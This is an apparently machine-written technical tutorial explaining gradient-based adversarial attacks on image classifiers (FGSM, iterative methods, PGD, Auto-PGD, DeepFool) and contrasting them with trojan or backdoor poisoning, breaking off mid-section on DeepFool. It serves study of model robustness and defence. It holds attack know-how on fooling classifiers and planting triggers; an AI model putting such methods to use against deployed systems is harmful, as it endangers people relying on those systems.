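# Gradient-based adversarial examples against neural classifiers, and how they differ from trojans

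## What are adversarial examples and trojans?

Adversarial examples and trojans are two kinds of attack that make a normally working machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into the model itself. It stays inactive until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in an input. Most experiments on either attack use image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

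Suppose the makers of a traffic-sign classifier train it honestly, and an attacker later gets a copy. The attacker picks a photograph of a stop sign, works out which pixels the classifier is most sensitive to, and changes their values slightly. A person still sees a stop sign, but the classifier outputs a speed limit. Because the attacker fitted the changes to one photograph and one model, they may not work on any other.

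Now suppose the attacker acts earlier and trains the classifier to read any stop sign with a post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. This is the classic case in TrojAI's *Introduction*, a guide to trojans from a US research effort that began in 2019. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the same example, with the sign read as 80 km/h. The classifier still reads stop signs without a note correctly, so ordinary testing shows nothing wrong. To carry out the attack, the attacker only has to put a post-it note on a stop sign, without computing anything.

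Someone who sees only a sticker on a road sign can't tell whether it is an adversarial example or the trigger for a trojan, because the difference is whether anyone tampered with the model beforehand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an experiment in which researchers fooled a classifier that nobody had tampered with by putting black and white stickers, optimised against the model, on road signs.

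Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on inputs back to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found that following a gradient is an efficient way to produce inputs that fool a classifier, and one group coined the term "adversarial examples". The first trojan of the post-it kind, BadNets, came later, in 2017.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, *x*. A small colour image, 32 pixels on a side, has red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in total. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1. A neural network passes *x* through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. A network may have millions of weights, written together as θ, and they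 normally stay fixed after training.

The last layer produces one score per category. These scores are the logits, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The category with the largest *p* is the classifier's answer. Suppose a toy sign classifier has only three categories, "stop", "speed limit" and "yield". If a photograph of a stop sign gives logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax outputs are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. These look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a score of 0.844 are right 84% of the time.

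Training needs a number that measures how wrong an output is. For classifiers that number is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score on the correct category *y*:

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_y$$

In the toy case the loss is 0.17. If the logits had been 2.5, 3 and 1, the classifier would have chosen "speed limit", the score for "stop" would have been only 0.348, and the loss would have been 1.05. The loss grows without limit as the score for the correct category approaches zero.

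### One loss, two gradients

The loss depends on the weights and on the image, so it is possible to differentiate it with respect to either. Training uses the weights. For each weight, the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>*L* gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program moves every weight a small step the other way, with a step size η, and repeats this over many labelled images:

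$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y)$$

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using the input gradient, ∇<sub>x</sub>*L*. This gradient has one entry for each of the image's 3,072 brightness values, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the one used in training, so anyone who can train a network also has the tools to attack one.

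A network with a single layer makes the kinship exact. Let the logits be *z* = *Wx*, where *W* is a table of weights with one row per category, and let *e*<sub>y</sub> be a list with a 1 at the correct category and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x L = W^{\top}(p - e_y)$$

Both contain the same error term, *p* − *e*<sub>y</sub>, which in the toy case is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). Training multiplies this error by the image to work out how to correct the weights, while the attacker multiplies it by the weights to get a map of the image. The map's entries are positive where a brighter pixel would favour "speed limit" or "yield" over "stop", and negative where a darker pixel would. The simplest gradient attack, the signed-gradient attack, uses only the sign of each entry.

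Trojans are usually learned through the gradient with respect to the weights, θ. If an attacker slips doctored images into the training set, the victim's training run updates θ on those images, and the weights come to encode the post-it rule along with everything else the classifier learns.

The input gradient works well on images because pixel brightness varies continuously, so a small step in any direction gives another valid image as long as the values stay between 0 and 1. Vassilev and colleagues point out that text lacks this property. Words are discrete, so a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

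### How large a change is

The perturbation, δ, is the altered image minus the original. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

(Strictly, ℓ0 isn't a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves its ℓ0 size the same. Everyone calls it one anyway.)

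Which of two changes is smaller can depend on which of the four measures is used. The table compares a faint haze over the whole 32-by-32 image with a small white sticker on a black background.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| A patch of 5 by 5 pixels turned from black to white | 75 | 75 | 8.66 | 1 |

The sticker is the smaller change under the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms, but the haze is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, by a factor of about 32 in the case of ℓ∞. The phrase "a small perturbation" is therefore ambiguous unless the norm is specified.

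The budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbation δ in the chosen norm, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The budget roughly approximates the requirement that a person should still see the original object, which is hard to define formally. The approximation is rough because even an inconspicuous sticker can far exceed an ℓ∞ budget.

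The definition of a trojan doesn't limit how much the trigger can change the input, but the trigger needs to be rare. TrojAI explains that a trigger that appeared often in normal use or in test data would set off the hidden behaviour by accident and reveal the attack. The attacker also wants a trigger that is easy to place in the scene at the right moment. A post-it works well because it is both rare and easy to place.

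### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, an attack on an image of a stop sign is untargeted if any label other than "stop sign" will do, and targeted if the label must be "speed limit 80". Targeted attacks are harder, because any image that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. Gao and colleagues note that trojans are usually targeted, since the attacker picks the label when planting the rule.

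Attacks on inputs also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute the input gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send in images and see the output, which may be a full set of scores or just a label. Vassilev and colleagues add a gray-box range for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Their definition of white-box access is stricter than usual and includes knowledge of the training data.

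White-box access is a strong assumption to make about a criminal attacker. Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case, which is reasonable for a test but is little evidence of what attackers do in practice. In one real-world case they report, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images using methods passed on from others, without gradients or any other optimisation.

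### Keeping score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive a label the attacker wants.

Some invented figures show how clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate relate. Suppose a sign classifier without a trojan gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, for a clean accuracy of 95%. Under an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it gets 300 right, for a robust accuracy of 30%. The attack has flipped 650 of the 950 images that were originally classified correctly, a success rate of 68%. Papers that use all 1,000 images as the denominator would report 70% for the same experiment, because they also count the 50 images the classifier got wrong before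 the attack.

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that the tested one missed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate together measure how well a trojan works, and the attacker wants both to be high. The post-it classifier might keep a clean accuracy of 94.8% while it classifies 99% of the stop signs with notes as speed limits. A buyer who measures only clean accuracy would find nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out test images cannot reveal a trojan, because none of those images contains the trigger.

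### Where each attack enters the life of a model

NIST names attacks by the stage at which they occur in a model's life, which runs from data collection through training and distribution to deployment. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters inputs to a deployed model, and these altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training through either the data (data poisoning) or the model and its parameters (model poisoning). NIST classifies trojans as poisoning attacks and calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern".

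| Stage | What the attacker changes | Result | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training images, sometimes their labels | Trojan | Backdoor poisoning |
| Training | The training process or the model's parameters | Trojan | Model poisoning |
| Distribution | The finished model, at a supplier | Trojan | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| Deployment | The input | Adversarial example | Evasion |

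A trojan also requires someone to add the trigger to the input at deployment, for example by putting a post-it on a sign. Evasion attacks happen at this same stage. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor (trojan) attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

"Poisoning" is less clearly defined than the table suggests. The NIST glossary ties it to the training stage, but the same taxonomy describes model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model. TrojAI includes tampering with a finished model while it is stored by a vendor or in transit to the user. Gao and colleagues give a broader list of six places where a trojan can be introduced: code libraries, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative training, and the model after deployment. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine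 Learning*, divide the life cycle into five stages and treat attacks on the weights as a separate class from backdoors and adversarial examples. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) makes the same three-way split.

NIST is revising its scheme. The latest final edition is from March 2025, but on 9 November 2026 Hamin (2026) and four co-authors released a draft successor, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions rather than only classify inputs.

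Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out because it requires some control over training. The real-world cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; mass emails meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. They don't describe a hidden trigger in any of these cases.

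Adversarial examples and trojans are usually contrasted in three ways. An adversarial example requires access only to the input of a deployed model and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a trojan requires earlier access to the model or to whatever produces it. An attacker computes a new adversarial perturbation for each input but can reuse one trojan trigger on all of them. The form of an adversarial perturbation also depends on the victim model, while the attacker can choose the trigger freely.

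Gao and colleagues state nearly all of this explicitly, but they also describe a case that complicates the contrast. Some perturbations cause errors on many different images in a model that nobody has tampered with, which Gao and colleagues call a "ghost" backdoor. Later sections test each part of the contrast against cases like this one.

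## How does a gradient produce a misclassified input?

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem over the input, with the weights held fixed. The two groups that developed gradient attacks in 2013 posed this problem in opposite ways. One limited how much the input could change and searched within that limit for the worst output, while the other chose a wrong label and searched for the input closest to the original that the classifier would give that label.

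### The two attacks of 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, limited the distance. They attacked detectors that compute a single score, *g*(*x*), and flag a file as malicious when the score is positive. The attacker looks for an altered input *x*′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max}$$

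where *d* is a measure of distance that suits the application. The algorithm starts at *x*, takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of *g*, and moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if the step has carried it outside. It repeats this until the score stops falling.

The main test used malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. With each detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the features.

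Many researchers had hoped that nonlinear detectors would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017) that the makers of another PDF detector tried the most aggressive evasion they could think of against a nonlinear SVM, and it worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. The gradient attack later proved effective against nonlinear detectors too.

Neural networks resisted the attack better in the test by Biggio and colleagues, but mostly because the attack stalled. Far from the boundary between the two classes, the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless files, the descent resumed.

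Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose the label instead. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, they wanted the perturbation δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the classifier answer *t*. That condition is awkward to handle, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. So they replaced it with a penalty, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

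$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(\theta; x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as the score for *t* rises. If *c* is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, and if *c* is too small, the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The attacker tries a range of values and keeps the image closest to the original that receives the label *t*. For each value of *c*, Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with a version of L-BFGS that kept every pixel within its valid range. L-BFGS is a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves.

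The perturbations were tiny. On AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, the average (root-mean-square) change was 0.0065 per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, an average change of 0.058 made a network with two hidden layers misclassify every image. Random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never points in the right direction.

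### One step along the sign

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations for every image and has to run again for each value of *c*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got by with one gradient per image. They returned to the version of the problem with a fixed budget and replaced the loss near *x* with its first-order expansion:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L$$

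An ℓ∞ budget lets each δ<sub>i</sub> take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel value moves the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of each *g*<sub>i</sub> matters. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, since moving it uses up none of the others' allowance. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

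$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y))$$

An ℓ2 constraint limits the sum of the squared pixel changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *g* · δ is at most ‖*g*‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as *g*, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε. Under ℓ1, the best step applies the full change ε to the single value with the largest gradient in magnitude. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists the closed-form solution for each norm.

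| Budget | Best step if the loss is linear | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(*g*) | ε‖*g*‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε *g* / ‖*g*‖₂ | ε‖*g*‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε on the value with the steepest gradient, 0 elsewhere | ε‖*g*‖∞ |

The ℓ1 rule explains a result from Biggio and colleagues' PDF test, which measured distance as the total number of added keywords. Against the linear SVM, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the maximum allowed, then moved on to the next. Korotkova and Katrutsa's ten-step ℓ1 attack on images was similarly concentrated. Against a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten categories, it changed fewer than three values per image on average. Accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.1%, but the ℓ1 budget of 64/255 was very small. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 would have an ℓ1 size almost 400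 times as large.

### A linear example with 3,072 inputs

Suppose a linear classifier takes a 32-by-32 colour image, with its 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means the answer is correct. One image scores +0.6.

With ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000314, but together they lower it by

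$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} = 0.964$$

The score drops to −0.364 and the answer is now wrong. (This assumes that no pixel value is so close to 0 or 1 that it lacks room to move.)

If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

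To flip the answer with random noise, the attacker would need a draw about 35 standard deviations from the average. The signed step is √3,072, or about 55, times as strong as random noise of the same size. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, the factor is 388.

In general, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the signed step moves the score by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight. They also proposed this effect as the reason adversarial examples exist, an argument that a later section examines.

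The best ℓ∞ step and the best ℓ2 step are identical here because all the weights have the same size. They differ if half the weights have size 0.019 and the other half 0.001. The average size is still 0.01, so the signed step still lowers the score by 0.964. An ℓ2 step of the same Euclidean length, 1.74, lowers it by 1.30. This step changes the heavily weighted input values by 11.3/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the others by 0.6/255.

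The gradient of a linear score is the same for every image, so the attacker can reuse one perturbation on all of them. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so attackers normally compute a new perturbation for each one.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change this large. The result on a deeper network was more telling, because the linear approximation was not guaranteed to work there. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

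### Why one step can fail

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image, then moves the full distance ε as if the slope were constant. Suppose that shifting one pixel by δ brightness steps changes the loss by 0.4δ − 0.05δ², and the budget is 8 steps. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 8, where the loss is back at its starting value. An attacker who moves two brightness steps at a time and measures the slope again after each move stops at δ = 4, where the loss peaks.

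Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, built this into an attack, the basic iterative method:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left( x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta; x_k, y)) \right), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" changes each value by one brightness level per step and uses the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. When ε is 8, that gives 10 steps, two more than a value needs to reach the limit.

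They also wrote a targeted version for ImageNet, which has many closely related categories. An untargeted attack there may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version picks the label with the lowest score on the clean image and takes gradient steps that lower the loss for that label, so a successful attack might change the prediction from a dog to an aeroplane.

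*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared one-step and many-step attacks. The table gives the accuracy of two ImageNet networks under attacks aimed at the least likely label. One network was trained normally, and the other was also trained on one-step adversarial examples. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
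|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary training, many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on one-step examples, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Trained on one-step examples, many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The one-step attack stops improving at ε = 4 and gets slightly worse at 16, even though a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. With many steps, the attack gets stronger at every budget. The second network would have looked nearly immune in a single-step test, but its accuracy was only 3.0% against the iterative attack at ε = 8.

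Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images can score higher on them than on clean images, which is another reason to distrust FGSM as a test of such networks. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label in a simple, predictable way, so the perturbation carries information about the label, which the network can learn to use.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points to the iterative attack. The result, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the standard white-box attack. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

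1. Add a random perturbation to the image, with every value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the budget: cut any total change larger than ε down to ε, and any pixel value outside 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows. The attack succeeds on an image if any run does.

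For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the target and reverses the sign in step 3. For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 moves the input a distance α along the normalised gradient, and step 4 shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

A random start helps when the slope at the original image is flat or misleading, and several starts can lead to different peaks in the loss. Restarts made a modest difference on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 91.8% under one PGD run of 100 steps, and 89.3% when the attacker chose the best of 20 such runs.

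PGD can't use its whole budget unless its steps add up to at least that much. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These steps total 0.4 and 14/255, so both exceed the budget.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, in tests on network-security data, PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM and overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.10, whereas FGSM uses the full budget ε in one step. The paper treats the effect as peculiar to normalised tabular data, but PGD on images is limited in the same way if its steps add up to less than ε.

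### The choice of loss

In ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, an untargeted iterative attack at ε = 8 left the ordinary network with 26.4% accuracy, about the same as a single-step attack. The version aimed at the least likely label left it with 1.8%. This is puzzling because the second attack had a narrower goal, and any wrong answer lowers accuracy equally.

The cross-entropy loss probably explains this. In the toy sign classifier of the previous section, an image of a stop sign gave logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield", and the error term *p* − *e*<sub>y</sub> was (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). Multiplying the weights of the last layer by 100 changes the logits to 400, 200 and 100 but doesn't change the classifier's answer on any image. The softmax score for "stop" is then 1 to within the computer's rounding, so the error term is (0, 0, 0) and the input gradient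 is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves. An attacker who aims for "yield" instead has an error term of (1, 0, −1), which gives a usable gradient.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better without changing any of the classifier's answers. The flat regions that stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack in 2013 have a similar origin. Their network's gradient contained the factor *g*(1 − *g*), which is nearly zero when the output is close to 0 or 1.

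One remedy is to build the loss directly from the logits. Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy with two such losses, the CW loss (named after Carlini and Wagner) and their own difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y, \qquad L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Both losses are positive exactly when the classifier's answer is wrong, which is not true of cross-entropy. For the stop sign, multiplying the logits by 100 changes the CW loss from −2 to −200. The DLR loss stays at −0.67 because the factor of 100 cancels out.

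### Is PGD a "universal" attack?

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only gradients. They conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher losses than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand them all.

As part of their evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the budget, but the loss at these peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. They also reported that networks trained against PGD resisted other attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with the CW loss.

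Neither result fully supports the conjecture. The restarts all used the same loss and update rule, so they show only that PGD gives consistent results from different starting points. The comparison with other attacks covers only networks trained by one team, and cross-entropy happened to work well on them.

Croce and Hein tested a much wider range of networks, 43 from published papers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They compared fixed-step PGD with their own version, Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. The PGD row uses the setting that most often did best, with steps of ε/4 and momentum, which carries part of each move into the next.

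| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a fixed step | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

With cross-entropy, the better step rule lowers average robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, which fits the conjecture reasonably well. Changing the loss but keeping the fixed step lowers it by more than four points, and changing both lowers it by more than six. All of these attacks use only gradients. PGD is therefore close to universal as a method for increasing a given loss, but a network that resists PGD on cross-entropy may still be fooled by PGD on another loss.

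Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the entire budget. At set checkpoints (after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 iterations, then at shorter intervals), it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. Auto-PGD later became part of AutoAttack, a standard test of defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still presents the same rule as the fix for PGD's problems.

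### What happens along the way

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeded. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 images for each of three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had trained on PGD examples with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The ordinary network typically failed at the first step, and PGD with three restarts made it misclassify all 10,000 test images.

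Durgule argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two PGD-trained networks ended with similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) but had robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2% at ε = 0.2. However, the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar losses.

At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A cosine of 0.20 corresponds to a turn of nearly 80 degrees, so on the second network the starting gradient almost immediately stops matching the current one. One-step attacks do worst under these conditions. The two networks were about equally robust at this budget, so a steady gradient does not indicate a weak network. This evidence comes from a single small architecture.

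Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that taking the sign of the gradient amounts to dividing each entry by its absolute value. The step therefore stays the same length however gentle the slope becomes, and the attack may never settle on a peak. In the one-pixel example above, where the peak is at δ = 4, steps of 3 go from 0 to 3 to 6, then alternate between 3 and 6 forever.

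Tao and colleagues replace the sign of the gradient with a rule called AdaGrad, which divides each entry of the gradient by the root-mean-square of all the gradients so far at that pixel and also shortens the steps over time. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 10 steps, AdaGrad made an ordinary ResNet-34 network misclassify 99.8% of the images, compared with 98.7% for PGD.

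Most of that gap probably comes from PGD's random starting point rather than its use of the sign. All the attacks used steps of ε/10, so ten steps add up to ε, and from a random start PGD often couldn't reach the far side of the budget. The basic iterative method, which also uses the sign but starts from the original image, reached 99.6%, only two images in 1,000 behind AdaGrad. The larger gains that Tao and colleagues report are for attacks that use momentum to fool networks the attacker can't see, which a later section covers.

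They also prove that AdaMI, their momentum-based version, converges to the highest loss within the budget. The proof assumes that the loss is concave there, so that climbing from any starting point leads to the same maximum value. They defend this assumption by noting that the budget is small. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues had found many separate peaks within the budget around a single image, with the loss dipping between them.

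## How do attacks find the smallest change that works?

PGD and its relatives search within a fixed budget, so for each image they show only whether some change of size ε or less fools the classifier. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that does:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The attack produces a distance for each image, and a set of these distances gives robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the distances for four images are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, where 0 means the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong. Robust accuracy is then 75% at a budget of 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1.

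Finding the smallest change that works is harder than raising the loss within a budget. PGD can keep δ within a size limit by shrinking or clipping it, but no similar formula moves an image into the region that the network mislabels. The distance an attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest distance that works, just as measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

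### Exact distances for a linear classifier

A linear classifier is the exception, because its smallest perturbation has an exact formula. The classifier in the previous section had 3,072 inputs, weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a score of +0.6 on one image. The distance to the boundary is 0.6 divided by the most that a perturbation of size 1 can lower the score.

| Norm | Most that a perturbation of size 1 can lower the score | Distance to the boundary |
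|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 30.72 | 0.0195, or about 5/255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.554 | 1.08 |
| ℓ1 | 0.01 | 60 |
| ℓ0 | 0.01, if the value can move by a full 1 | 60 values |

At these distances the score is exactly zero, so the attacker must change the input slightly more, which under ℓ0 means changing a 61st value. A value can move by a full 1 only if it starts at 0 or 1. On a mid-grey image each value can move by only 0.5, so the attacker must change 121 values.

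The same evenly spread perturbation is best under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but the ℓ0 solution is very different. Its 61 changes have an ℓ2 length of 7.8, about seven times the minimum, and an ℓ∞ size about 50 times the minimum.

### DeepFool

The boundary of a deep network is curved, but the gradient gives a linear approximation to it near any point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack by applying the linear formula again and again. If the sign of a single score *f* determines the answer, each step is

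$$r_k = -\frac{f(x_k)}{\|\nabla f(x_k)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_k)$$

DeepFool moves the input the shortest distance to where the score would reach zero if its slope stayed constant. It then measures the slope at the new point and repeats until the label changes. In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding a root. If the score at distance δ is *e*<sup>−δ</sup> − 0.5, which crosses zero at 0.6931, the first three steps reach 0.5, 0.6756 and 0.6930. Each step falls short of the crossing, so DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to pass it.

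With several categories, the attack estimates the distance to each rival *k* of the current answer *y* as

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2}$$

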